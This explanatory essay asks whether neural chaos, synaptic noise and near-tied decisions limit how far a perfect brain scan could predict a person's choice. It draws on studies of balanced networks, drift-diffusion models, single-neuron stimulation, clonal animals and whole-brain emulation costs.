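An isolated neuron fires at nearly the same moments each time an experimenter injects the same fluctuating current into it. The irregular firing in the cortex therefore seems to come mainly from irregular input. The standard explanation is the *balanced state*, in which strong excitation and strong inhibition almost cancel.

Suppose a neuron fires when its voltage rises by one unit. In a short interval it receives about 100 excitatory spikes, each of which raises the voltage by a tenth of a unit, and about 100 inhibitory spikes, each of which lowers it by the same amount. The excitatory spikes alone would raise the voltage by ten units, but the inhibitory spikes cancel most of that. If the spikes arrive at random, each total of 100 varies by about √100, or 10, spikes, which is worth one unit. The average effect is therefore near zero, but the fluctuations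 are just large enough to make the neuron fire now and then. Whether it fires at a particular moment depends on the small difference between two large totals, so a single extra spike can push it over the threshold.

A balanced network fires irregularly without any outside source of randomness, but irregular firing is not necessarily chaotic. In early work, Van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky studied model neurons that are either on or off and found an infinite Lyapunov exponent, but other researchers used a slightly more realistic neuron and found that small disturbances die out.

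*Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State* (Monteforte and Wolf, 2010) calculated all the Lyapunov exponents for networks of theta neurons. The theta neuron is a simple model that includes the upstroke of a spike, the brief period when the voltage keeps rising by itself. These networks were chaotic without noise. The chaos came from the wiring, since neither a single theta neuron nor a network in which every neuron connects to every other is chaotic. At any moment only a small group of neurons accounted for most of the growth in errors, but the group kept changing, and over time nearly all neurons contributed equally.

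Monteforte and Wolf also added up the positive exponents to get the entropy rate, the rate at which a forecaster's knowledge of the starting state goes out of date. It was roughly one bit (one yes-or-no answer) for each spike a neuron fired. At exactly one bit, a network of 2,000 neurons that each fire once a second would lose 2,000 bits a second, so a forecaster would need about 120,000 bits of information about the starting state to predict a minute of its spikes. Experiments suggest that a spike in the sensory cortex carries about one bit about the stimulus, so the network would lose information about as fast as the senses supply it. Monteforte and Wolf infer that spike patterns can hardly preserve sensory information beyond the immediate response.

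### Stable to a nudge, unstable to a missing spike

The networks in which disturbances die out consist of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. In this model, the voltage rises with input and slowly leaks away. The neuron fires and resets as soon as the voltage reaches a threshold, and the model leaves out the spike's upstroke. *Reservoirs of Stability* (Monteforte and Wolf, 2011) examined inhibitory networks of these neurons and confirmed that no Lyapunov exponent is positive. A small enough error in the starting voltages dies out within tens of milliseconds, although the firing looks as irregular as in a chaotic network.

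Removing a single spike left the neurons that would have received it less inhibited, and one of them typically fired an extra spike, which almost exactly made up for the missing one. The average firing rate barely changed. But the detailed state of the network diverged exponentially from the state it would have had, at a rate of about 0.9 × *Kν*, where *K* is the number of inputs to each neuron and *ν* is the average firing rate. With 1,000 inputs and ten spikes a second, the difference grows by a factor of 2.7 about every tenth of a millisecond.

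Both results are true of the same network because a Lyapunov exponent describes errors so small that they never add or remove a spike, or change the order in which spikes arrive. Monteforte and Wolf picture each stable trajectory as running along the inside of a narrow tube, which they call a flux tube. A disturbance that leaves the network inside its tube dies out. One that pushes it into another tube starts a different future, because neighbouring tubes separate exponentially. For a disturbance of size *ε*, the probability of such a separation is

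*P* = 1 − exp(−*ε*/*R*)

where *R* is the typical radius of a tube. If *ε* is a hundredth of *R*, the chance is about 1%. If the two are equal, it is 63%.

The tubes' radius is proportional to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of neurons, so a network with a million times as many neurons has tubes a thousand times narrower. In an infinitely large network, the tubes would have no width and every disturbance would grow. This may be why van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky found extreme chaos and others found stability. The result depends on whether the theorist first makes the disturbance infinitely small or the network infinitely large.

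Real neurons do have an upstroke. In *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024) used a version of the theta neuron in which they could adjust how abruptly the upstroke begins. A faster upstroke is more unstable but ends sooner, so an input is less likely to arrive during it. As the upstroke became more abrupt, chaos at first grew stronger, and the largest Lyapunov exponent rose to a peak. The exponent then fell, and eventually the network became stable.

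Between the peak and full stability, the network was in a regime that Engelken and colleagues call *sparse chaos*. It was nearly stable for long periods, but when an input happened to reach a neuron in the middle of its upstroke, errors grew very quickly for a moment, with only a few neurons involved. This is closer to Maxwell's picture of occasional unstable points than to steady growth, except that the unstable moments occur in single neurons. Engelken and colleagues argue that neurons in the cortex have the properties that put a network in this regime. But larger networks need a more abrupt upstroke to become stable, and networks with strong enough excitation between neurons remain chaotic however abrupt the upstroke is.

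All of these calculations leave out noise, which largely determines whether a real brain can be predicted. The stability of a flux tube would help Ruth's simulator only if nothing pushed her brain out of the tube overnight. Monteforte and Wolf found that a single synapse failing once has some chance of doing so, and that this chance does not shrink as the network grows, because the disturbance and the tube shrink together. If synapses in the living cortex fail most of the time, they constantly cause such disturbances. Sparse chaos would let the simulator predict somewhat further ahead, but each unstable moment would still amplify any noise that had entered since the last one.

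### Neurons that respond precisely to touch

Some neurons in the cortex fire with a precision that seems hard to reconcile with the way one extra spike spreads. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) trained mice to locate a pole with a single whisker. They filmed the whisker to time each touch to the millisecond while recording from 31 neurons in layer 4 of the barrel cortex. This layer receives signals from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals from deeper in the brain.

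One neuron's spike count varied widely between trials, but the mouse also moved its whisker differently on each one. Over the whole period in which the pole was present, the variance of the count was 7.5 times its average, whereas the two would be equal for independent random spikes. Most of the irregularity disappeared when the researchers lined up the spikes with the touches. Across the 31 neurons, about 71% of spikes fell in short windows after a touch, and these windows together made up 15% of the time the mice spent exploring.

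The variance of the responses was often as low as possible. Some variation is unavoidable because a neuron cannot fire a fraction of a spike. A neuron that averages 0.3 spikes per touch varies least when it fires one spike on 30% of touches and none on the rest, which gives a variance of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. Independent random firing would give a variance of 0.3. In simulations based on the recordings, the pooled activity of 15 neurons was enough to detect 95% of touches.

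Hires and colleagues show that much of the apparent noise in the cortex may be unmeasured input. This weakens any argument that infers chaos from irregular firing, but London and colleagues argue from the measured effect of an added spike. The two groups also looked at different neurons. London and colleagues injected their pulses in layer 5, and when Hires and colleagues recorded near there, only 24% of spikes were tied to touch. London and colleagues had also acknowledged that a rapidly changing stimulus can produce precisely timed spikes as it passes through the cortex. They meant their conclusion to apply to slowly changing stimuli and more complex processing.

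Nolte and colleagues found both precision and chaos in their simulated circuit. In every run, they supplied its 310 incoming fibres with the same spikes, recorded from the thalamus of rats during whisker movements. The voltages in different runs became more alike, and a small group of neurons fired at nearly the same times in each run. The effect spread well beyond the neurons that the thalamus reaches directly, though its fibres supply only 7% of the connections onto neurons in layer 4 and a smaller share in the layers below. When the researchers replaced the circuit's own response with spikes from a run without a stimulus, only neurons close to the incoming fibres still fired reliably. The connections that amplify noise without a stimulus also pass on the reliable response.

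The influence of the starting state, however, faded as fast as before. When the researchers restarted two runs from an identical state in the middle of the stimulus, the runs soon resembled each other no more than any two runs with the same input. They stayed partly alike because they were still receiving the same signals. A simulator who knew exactly what would touch Ruth's hand at noon might be able to predict, without the midnight scan, when some of her neurons would respond. But no real hand receives exactly the same touch twice, and Nolte and colleagues describe the reliability in their runs as an upper limit.

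The contrary evidence is therefore strongest for sudden stimuli and for neurons close to the senses. Ruth's decision is more likely to form over hours, while she lies in a dark room with little sensory input. The simulated circuit was least reliable during that kind of activity.

### Why EEG has not settled the question

The experiments and models described so far deal with small pieces of cortex. To study the whole brain, researchers have often used electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. In the 1980s several groups reported that EEG recordings showed signs of a simple kind of chaos, which a few variables could produce. Others soon objected that the same methods can produce similar signs from random noise.

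The methods begin with a single voltage trace. The analyst takes the voltage at several moments, a fixed interval apart, and treats the values as the coordinates of a point. Repeating this along the whole trace produces a cloud of points. If the trace comes from a deterministic system with few variables, the cloud has the same essential shape as the set of states the system visits. The analyst can then look for two stretches of the trace that start out alike and measure how quickly they separate, or estimate the cloud's dimension, which is roughly the number of variables needed to locate a point in it.

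Random noise can also make two similar stretches of a recording separate, and a program will still fit a positive exponent to the result. One safeguard is to scramble the recording in a way that keeps its rhythms but destroys any other pattern, then run the same analysis on both versions. If the results differ, the recording is more than the simplest kind of noise. However, noise that has passed through a system with thresholds, such as a brain, can also produce a difference without any chaos.

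EEG recordings also contain far too little data. In a cloud of dimension *D*, the number of pairs of points closer together than a distance *r* is proportional to *r* raised to the power *D*. To see this pattern as *r* varies by a factor of ten, the analyst needs at least 10ᴰ pairs. One minute of EEG at 250 measurements a second gives 15,000 points, or about 110 million pairs, so the analyst can't detect any dimension above eight. An hour raises the limit only to between eleven and twelve, and by then the person may have become drowsy, so the recording no longer describes one steady system. The chaotic networks of Monteforte and Wolf had dimensions comparable to the number of neurons in them. Detecting a dimension of even 100 would take a recording far longer than the age of the universe.

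The electrodes are also poorly suited to detecting chaos among spikes, because each one picks up the combined activity of a very large number of neurons, and this average can hide what single neurons do. In the balanced networks, the loss of one spike changed which neurons fired but hardly affected how many. Engelken and colleagues changed their networks from chaotic to stable while firing rates and irregularity stayed almost the same. An EEG could therefore look like noise, or even like a regular rhythm, while the underlying spikes were chaotic.

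The whole brain is chaotic in the strict mathematical sense if small errors keep growing in even one region, because that growth makes the brain's largest Lyapunov exponent positive. The local evidence therefore makes chaos in the whole brain likely, but does not prove it, because signals from other regions could suppress the growth. The evidence gives much less reason to think that an extra spike would alter the large, slow rhythms that an EEG records. Testing that would require comparing the rhythms with and without the spike from the same starting state, and a living brain cannot be run twice from the same state.

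## Whether differences in spikes change what a person does

Two copies of Ruth's brain could differ in almost every spike within half a second and still produce the same sentence. The muscles of the tongue, lips and chest that produce speech each respond to the combined signals of many neurons over a period much longer than one spike. The simulated circuit that Nolte and colleagues restarted shows how quickly spike patterns diverge, but it modelled neither muscles nor decisions, so it can't show whether these differences affect behaviour. How far chaos in the cortex limits a forecast of Ruth's choice depends on how often differences in spikes change what she does instead of cancelling out.

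### How the brain absorbs small differences

Averaging over many neurons removes much of the irregularity of single neurons. Suppose a movement depends on the average firing of a large group, and each neuron fires about 10 spikes in a second, give or take 3. If the neurons vary independently, the average of *N* neurons varies √*N* times less than a single neuron does, so the average of 10,000 neurons would vary by only 0.03 spikes.

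Real neurons share some of their inputs and therefore tend to vary together, which limits how much averaging can reduce the variation. If the correlation between each pair is *c*, the variance of the average cannot fall below *c* times the variance of one neuron. With a correlation of 0.01, the average in this example still varies by about 0.3 spikes, however many neurons are averaged.

Averaging over time can also keep chaos from distorting a network's estimate. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) describes a model by Yu Terada and Taro Toyoizumi in which a chaotic network receives sensory information about where an object is. Each neuron stands for one direction, such as north or north-east. Which neuron is firing changes irregularly from moment to moment, but over time each neuron's share of the firing roughly matches the probability that the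 object lies in its direction. However, a brain that had to act at once, on whichever neuron was firing, would act unpredictably.

AI Impacts argues that if brain activity is not chaotic at some scale between molecules and behaviour, the randomness of the molecules averages out at that scale and does not affect larger scales. Behaviour might still be chaotic, but the uncertainty would come from the person's surroundings rather than from inside her cells.

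Stable patterns of activity also absorb small disturbances. Neurons that strongly excite one another can keep one another firing, and they return to the same pattern after a small disturbance. Neuroscientists call such a pattern an attractor state. Two copies of Ruth's brain in the same attractor state could have entirely different spike times and still hold the same word or intention in mind.

Ruth uses her senses to correct many of the errors that remain. When she reaches for a cup, she sees if her hand is going astray and adjusts it, so the two copies would move their hands along slightly different paths and both pick up the cup. Other people correct some errors too. If one copy forgets to send her answer at noon, the employer will call her at five past.

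### When two options are nearly tied

Small differences can still get through when a person is close to undecided. Psychologists often describe a choice between two options with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which a running total starts at zero and moves up and down. Evidence for the favoured option pushes the total up at an average rate *v*, while noise of strength *s* jostles it in both directions. The person chooses the favoured option if the total reaches an upper bound, +*a*, before it reaches a lower bound, −*a*. The probability of this is

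*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−2*va*/*s*²))

The formula is easiest to understand if the total moves in single steps, up with probability *p* and down with probability *q*, and each bound is *n* steps away. Any path that ends at the upper bound contains *n* more steps up than down. Swapping its ups and downs gives a mirror-image path that ends at the lower bound, and the original path is (*p*/*q*)ⁿ times as likely as its mirror image. Since every path to the upper bound has such a mirror image, the odds in favour of the upper bound are (*p*/*q*)ⁿ to one. If each step goes up with a probability of 55% and the bounds are ten steps away, the odds are about 7.4 to one, which is a probability of about 88%. As the steps become smaller and more frequent, the odds approach exp(2*va*/*s*²) to one, which gives the formula.

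If *va*/*s*² is 0, the evidence favours neither option and each wins 50% of the time. At 0.5 the favoured option wins 73% of the time, and at 2 it wins 98%. These percentages would be the highest accuracy possible for a simulator that had the exact strength of Ruth's preference for each job but could not predict the noise.

A person can make noise less important by taking longer over a decision, which in the model means a higher bound. Doubling *a* squares the odds, so an option that was chosen 73% of the time is now chosen 88% of the time. If *v* is zero, the total takes an average time of *a*²/*s*² to reach one bound or the other, so doubling *a* makes the person deliberate four times as long, but each option still has a 50% chance.

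The noise term includes anything that makes the same person choose differently on different occasions, and some of that variation can be predicted. If Ruth is less adventurous when she has slept badly, a simulator could adjust *v* for her tiredness. Only the variation that comes from unforeseeable spikes limits prediction however good the data are.

Webb, Rolls and colleagues (2011), in *Noise in Attractor Networks in the Brain Produced by Graded Firing Rate*, simulated a network in which the random timing of spikes decides which of two options wins. Most of their runs used 500 neurons, including two groups of 40 excitatory neurons, with each group representing one option. The neurons in each group excited one another, and each group suppressed the other through inhibitory neurons. Every neuron also received about 2,400 randomly timed spikes a second from outside the network. After two seconds,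 both groups received the same small increase in input. Within about a second, on average, one group had jumped to a high firing rate and silenced the other.

With equal input, each group won about half the time. The researchers had chosen settings under which the network, without noise, would have stayed in its stable resting state even with the extra input. Random spikes therefore determined both when a group won and which one it was. Attractor states make forecasting easier once a group has won, because their stability masks differences in spikes. Before that, they make it harder, because competition between the groups can turn a difference of a few spikes into a different choice.

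The noise came from the program's random numbers, not from chaos, but irregular spikes would have much the same effect whatever produced them. It is less clear whether noise would still matter in a network as large as those in the brain. In 149 of 1,000 trials with 500 neurons, noise made the simplest version of the network decide before any evidence had arrived. When the neurons had unequal firing rates, as real ones do, this happened in 270 trials. With 4,000 neurons and unequal rates, the network correctly stayed at rest in 98% of runs. In an infinitely large network whose neurons varied independently, the noise would vanish.

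Webb and colleagues argue that real networks are small enough for spike noise to affect choices. A neuron in the cortex receives about 4,000 to 9,000 connections from other excitatory neurons in the same network, and in their earlier simulations, noise still affected choices when each neuron had 4,096 connections. A decision about a job may draw on many such networks, and averaging across them could reduce the noise below that of a single network. A perfectly balanced choice would still be unpredictable, but fewer choices would be close enough to balanced for the noise to matter.

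### How much one neuron can change

Experiments on rats show that activity in a single neuron can change what an animal does. Houweling and Brecht (2008), in *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, trained rats to respond to weak electrical stimulation of the barrel cortex. The rats responded by licking, according to *What a single neuron contributes to perception and behaviour*. Houweling and Brecht then made one neuron at a time fire a short burst of spikes. The rats responded more often than on trials without stimulation, and on average the burst induced a response in 5% of trials.

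Effects varied greatly from one neuron to another, and were usually stronger, though less consistent, in neurons that were probably inhibitory. *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance* (Borst and Houweling, 2018) found that strong activity in one highly sensitive neuron could also improve a rat's detection of an ordinary touch. The neuron's location matters too. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* notes that stimulating one neuron in the thalamus had no such effect on behaviour.

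A result of 5% means that the burst did not change behaviour nineteen times out of twenty. Each burst contained 10 to 15 spikes, and London and colleagues estimated that a single spike causes about 28 others. Spikes therefore spread through a network much more readily than they change behaviour.

Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, measured how many neurons have to be activated before a mouse reliably notices. They trained mice to lick for sugar water when a laser activated neurons in the barrel cortex, then varied the number of neurons. The mice began to detect the stimulation when about 14 neurons were active, and their performance levelled off at about 37. They became more sensitive with practice. The mice detected the stimulation even though, as the laser activated more neurons, nearby ones fired less and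 kept the overall balance of activity about the same as without stimulation.

One puzzle is why a network that responds to one stimulated neuron does not also respond constantly to its own random spikes. In *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations*, Vasquez, Houweling and Tiesinga (2013) proposed that neurons with many outgoing connections tend to have few incoming ones. Random activity in the network would then seldom excite these neurons, but an experimenter could still make them fire directly. In simulations with 2,000 simplified neurons, this arrangement made the network more stable without making it less sensitive to stimulation. Nobody had yet established whether the barrel cortex is wired this way. If it is, experiments that stimulate neurons from outside exaggerate how much the brain's own noise affects behaviour.

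The animals had also spent many sessions learning to detect stimulation and had nothing else to decide. On the other hand, noise in a living brain soon affects a great many neurons, not just one. The experiments show that a decision can depend on a few neurons, but not how often this happens.

### Reading a choice before a person makes it

Researchers have tried to predict people's simple choices from earlier brain activity. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008) asked volunteers in a brain scanner to press a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. Letters appeared one after another on a screen, and the volunteers reported which letter was showing when they decided. About seven seconds before the reported decision, a computer program could use the pattern of activity near the front of the brain to predict which button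 a person would press. The lead time was up to ten seconds allowing for the slow response of the scanner's signal. But the predictions were only about 60% accurate, where guessing would give 50%.

In the drift-diffusion model, 60% corresponds to *va*/*s*² of about 0.2, which is close to a tie. Perhaps the state of the brain ten seconds earlier biases the choice slightly, and later noise decides the outcome. Or perhaps the earlier state largely settles the choice, but the scanner detects it only weakly because it averages over a great many neurons. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Lages and Jaworska (2012) also reported, in *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?*, that a program could predict such choices about as well from a person's previous choices alone. People who try to choose at random tend to fall into patterns, so part of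 what the scanner detects may be the memory of the last few presses.

Recordings from inside the brain give better predictions over shorter periods. Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally generated preactivation of single neurons in human medial frontal cortex predicts volition*, studied epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted in their brains for medical reasons. Using the activity of 256 neurons in an area involved in planning movement, they could predict with more than 80% accuracy that a person was about to decide to move, 0.7 seconds before the person reported deciding. They mainly predicted when someone would act, so their result is not directly comparable to a forecast of which button someone would press.

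Activity before a decision may not show that the brain has already decided. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that when people have no reason to move at one moment rather than another, random fluctuations in brain activity determine when that activity crosses the threshold for moving. If researchers align many recordings to the moment of movement and average them, they will see activity rising steadily beforehand, because they have selected moments when the fluctuations happened to be high. On this account, a forecaster might predict a crossing shortly before it happens, but not hours before.

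In all of these experiments, participants made choices that did not matter to them. They had no reason to prefer left or right, so these are the cases where noise should have the most influence. We cannot infer from the modest accuracy of these predictions how well a scan would predict Ruth's decision if she has wanted to live abroad for years.

### Identical animals that become different

If small differences can change single choices, they may also add up to lasting differences in character. Biologists test this by raising genetically identical animals in conditions as similar as possible. In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) studied the Amazon molly, an all-female fish whose offspring are clones of their mother. They raised 94 fish, some alone from birth and others in groups of four for their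 first week or first month. At seven weeks, they measured how far each fish swam in five minutes, repeating the test four times. Lasting differences between individuals accounted for about 30% of the variation in distance, and time spent with other fish had no clear effect.

In *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish* (2022), Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues photographed 26 clonal fish every three seconds during the day for their first 70 days. The fish already differed on the first day. Consistent differences between individuals accounted for 65% of the variation in swimming speed (a repeatability of 0.65). Fish that swam faster than others in the first week also tended to do so in the tenth, and the differences widened as the fish grew.

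The fanning out would be expected if early differences reinforced themselves, but it does not show where those differences came from. Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026), in *Born This Way*, repeated the experiment with 107 fish from 13 mothers. Differences between mothers explained 66% of the variation in swimming speed, while other differences between individual fish explained only 6%. For time spent near a shelter, mothers explained 2% and individual differences 27%. The mothers were also clones raised in similar conditions, and their speed did not predict their offspring's. They may have passed on differences in hormones or nutrients before birth. So a large part of the difference in speed arose before the fish had made any choices.

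Mice diverge as well. Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018), in *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, compared 40 genetically identical mice kept for three months in a large, varied enclosure with 40 kept in ordinary cages. The varied enclosure increased the differences between individuals in only some traits. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* followed 38 mice for 12 weeks in such an enclosure, using radio tags to record where they went. Some kept exploring widely, others explored less and less, and the gap between individuals grew. *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?* reviews an earlier study in which a mouse's history of roaming accounted for 20% of the variation in the growth of new neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Behaviour and brain structure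 may therefore reinforce each other, although a correlation does not show which comes first.

Studies of flies can use much larger samples. de Bivort, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Quantification of Behavioral Individuality From 80 Million Decisions Across 183,000 Flies*, measured the turns that flies made in Y-shaped mazes. Individual flies had their own habits, which can arise even among flies with the same genes and environment. Nobody knows what starts these differences. *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila* suggests that the cause could be anything from the random heat motion of molecules to how full the food containers were. It also notes that developing nervous systems can dampen such disturbances.

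In *Learning is a fundamental source of individuality*, Manna, Brea and colleagues (2026) traced a difference in flies' behaviour to where each fly was when a test began. They tested thousands of flies from 88 genetic lines, each in its own Y-shaped maze with one green arm and two blue ones. For half the flies, the green arm gave a mild shock. Each fly started in whichever arm it happened to be in when the test began, so some were shocked in the first second and others only after walking into the green arm. Among flies that received no shocks, the starting arm soon stopped affecting behaviour. Among those that could learn from shocks, groups that had started in different arms still behaved differently after 50 decisions.

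Manna and colleagues call this a butterfly effect, but it differs from the exponential growth of errors in the logistic map. The groups differed most at the first decision, and learning mainly kept that difference from fading. The effect of learning was also modest. In simulations of the flies, a model without learning lost much less accuracy than one that ignored how individuals already differed before the test. The experiment lasted only 20 minutes, so the effect may disappear once all the flies have learned which arm to avoid.

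Genes still matter. *Genetic and environmental sources of behavioural individuality* (Sweep, Royauté and Dochtermann, 2026) found that differences between individual crickets were about three times as large in an outbred population as in highly inbred lines. Together, the animal studies show that tiny differences can have lasting effects on behaviour, but no study has traced such an effect back to a stray spike. Lasting differences also help forecasters. Because a fish that swims fast tends to remain a fast swimmer, an observer who watches it for a week can predict its later behaviour without knowing what made it fast.

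### How one close choice can alter a life

The fly experiment suggests how a chance event can keep affecting an animal's behaviour after the activity that caused the event has ended. The event changes what the animal experiences and therefore what it learns, which affects its later choices. In the drift-diffusion model, the outcome of one choice changes *v* for the next.

Suppose Ruth arrives at a conference dinner tonight and sees two empty chairs. She has no reason to prefer either, so random activity in her brain determines where she sits. She ends up beside a woman who tells her how much she enjoyed working abroad. Ruth leaves with a clear preference that she did not have before, and the next day she easily chooses a job. A simulator that began with a perfect scan before dinner could have modelled every step of her later reasoning correctly and still predicted the wrong job, because it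 put her in the other chair.

The two chairs were equally attractive to Ruth, but they had very different consequences. The same can be true of an important decision. If a job abroad pays just enough more to make up for living far from her family, she values it the same as a job near them, but the two jobs may lead to very different lives. Thinking carefully keeps her from choosing a clearly worse job by accident, but it doesn't help her choose between two jobs she values equally.

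Later events outside the brain also cancel many differences. Ruth might meet the same woman over coffee, or hear similar stories from someone else. If she is ambitious, she may reach a senior post from either job. A chance event has lasting effects only if nothing later brings the person back to the course they would otherwise have taken.

How often this happens depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose a person makes ten nearly tied choices a day, and one in ten thousand changes her life for years. She would make a life-changing choice about once every three years. If only one in a million had that effect, it would happen on average once in 274 years, and most people would never experience it. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much depends on the frequency of life-changing choices, which people seldom recognise at the time.

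There is some indirect evidence about how common near-ties are. When a survey asks people the same questions a few weeks later, they change some of their answers. This suggests that many ordinary preferences are weak, though some of those people will have had good reasons to change their minds. Evidence about the consequences is harder to get because nobody can rerun a person's life with one choice changed. The closest substitute is a lottery that sends otherwise similar people to different schools or jobs. By following these people, researchers can measure how long a chance difference lasts in a human life, but not how often a few spikes are enough to cause one.

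## What would have to be measured and computed to simulate a particular brain

To forecast Ruth's choice from a scan, the simulation would need a map of which of her neurons connect to which, the strength of each synapse, the state of every cell at midnight, and the rules by which all of this changes. It would also need every input that will reach her brain from her body and surroundings before noon. Nobody has collected all of this for any animal, even a worm with 300 neurons.

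### What the scan would have to record

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cortex. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of synapses at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. The best count is 164 trillion, for the neocortex alone.

Tracing a brain's wiring requires images that show details about 10 nanometres across. A brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.2 × 10²¹ cubes of that width. At two bytes per cube, the images would fill 2.4 zettabytes, about a seventh of all the digital storage in the world in 2025. The largest piece of human brain imaged this finely is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Software found some 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in it, but when the researchers released the data, experts had fully checked only 104 of the cells.

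This kind of mapping also requires a dead brain, which technicians fix with chemicals and cut into very thin slices. Scanning Ruth this way would kill her before she could make the choice that the simulation is meant to predict. The images show structure but not voltages, and they reveal little about which molecules are present at each synapse. Researchers can infer some of what is missing. In one part of the mouse cortex, for example, the size of a synapse is a reliable guide to its strength. But the images can't show which neurons were about to fire at midnight.

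Instruments that record living neurons capture far fewer of them. In people undergoing surgery, a thin probe can follow up to about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Microscopes can follow about a million neurons in a mouse, roughly 1% of its brain, but they take only two pictures a second, too slow to show individual spikes. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at the same time. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible.

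Even a complete wiring diagram leaves out some of the ways neurons affect each other. Researchers activated a worm's neurons one by one, measured the effects between 23,433 pairs of neurons, and found that signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict. Neurons also release chemicals that drift beyond the synapse and alter other cells for seconds or hours, and most brain models omit them. Ruth will form new memories before noon, but many models also omit the slow strengthening and weakening of synapses through which a brain learns.

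### How much computing it would take

The amount of computing needed depends on how much detail the model has to include. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the University of Oxford gave a range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second. The estimates in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) run from 10¹¹ to 10⁴³. The table shows some of these estimates and how long El Capitan, a supercomputer capable of about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, would take at full speed to compute twelve hours of brain activity.

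| What the model includes | Operations per second | Time to compute twelve hours |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons and synapses | 10¹² to 10¹⁷ | Under a second to 48 minutes |
| Some of the processing inside each neuron | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ | 5 minutes to 3 days |
| Proteins and other fine structures | About 10²¹ | 11 months |
| Random motion of molecules | 10⁴³ | About 10²² years |

Ruth's simulator must finish by morning, so on this machine it could run the first level and perhaps part of the second. Real simulations run much more slowly than the table implies, because memory and the links between chips limit them more than arithmetic does. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model with 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses that ran on 14,012 graphics chips. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than a living brain, so simulating twelve hours of activity would have taken at least a month. The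 team also had to estimate the wiring from coarse brain scans, since nobody knows the individual connections.

### Forecasting the activity of small brains

Researchers have come closest to a complete model in small animals. They have about ten wiring diagrams of the worm *C. elegans*. A model called BAAIWorm (2024) connects 136 simulated neurons to a simulated body with 96 muscles, and it reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl towards an attractive chemical but little else of its behaviour. Models of the whole fruit fly brain, built from its wiring diagram, have correctly predicted which circuits control feeding and grooming. But nobody has simulated a fly brain in which every neuron shows at least its normal resting activity.

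These models reproduce what worms or flies typically do. To forecast one animal's brain activity, researchers usually train a neural network on recordings instead. With recordings from 284 worms, Simeon and colleagues (2024) forecast activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. From this trend, they estimated that forecasting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. The estimate assumes that the trend continues that far, which noise or chaos could prevent.

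The most thorough test so far uses a zebrafish larva, whose body is transparent enough for almost the whole brain to be imaged with a microscope. For *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) recorded 71,721 neurons in one six-day-old fish for two hours while it watched moving patterns and flashes of light. They used a protein that glows when a neuron is active and took a picture every 0.9 seconds. A forecasting model receives either 4 or 256 of these pictures and must predict each neuron's brightness in the next 32, which cover about half a minute.

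Lueckmann and colleagues compared the models with two simple forecasts. One used each neuron's average recent activity, and the other used its average response at the same point in earlier showings of the same pattern. Most models beat both overall. But when models were given only four pictures of the fish's brain activity and forecast half a minute ahead, only 53 of 120 runs beat the second forecast, which used the pattern the fish was about to see but not its recent brain activity.

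The forecasts improved with 256 pictures, about four minutes of activity. One of the best models predicted each neuron from that neuron's past alone, so the forecasts may reflect the usual activity of single neurons more than how the brain works. The models also do not forecast spikes. In the simulated circuit that Nolte and colleagues restarted, the influence of the starting state had disappeared after 400 milliseconds, less than half the time between two pictures of the fish.

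In another zebrafish model, which made each forecast from its own earlier forecasts, errors grew more slowly than linearly with time (*A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior*, 2025). This is only weak evidence against chaos, because the model's errors may be too large from the start to grow exponentially. A trained model can also fail to reproduce the error growth of the real system, as some machine-learning weather models do.

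It is not clear how much better these forecasts can become. The best model designed by people has an average error of 0.0182 on the benchmark's brightness scale when predicting one picture ahead. In *Aster* (2026), an AI system that writes and tests programs produced a model with the same error that used 1/190 as much computing. Both models may be close to the limit of what the recording allows, or they may share a weakness. Lueckmann and colleagues expect some error will always remain because the brain is partly random, but nobody knows how much. Other researchers are now reconstructing the same fish's wiring, which should allow a fairer test of models that simulate how neurons affect one another.

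### Why a perfect snapshot would soon be out of date

Suppose, purely for illustration, that errors in a simulation of Ruth's brain grew by a factor of *e* every 20 milliseconds. By the horizon formula, a scan 10¹⁵ times more accurate would extend the forecast by

20 ms × ln(10¹⁵) ≈ 20 ms × 34.5 ≈ 0.7 seconds

To extend the prediction by twelve hours, the scan would have to improve by a factor of *e* raised to the power 2,160,000, a number with more than 900,000 digits. This assumes that errors grow by a factor of *e* every 20 milliseconds. The assumption is not taken from Nolte's circuit, where a similar figure described the effect of noise.

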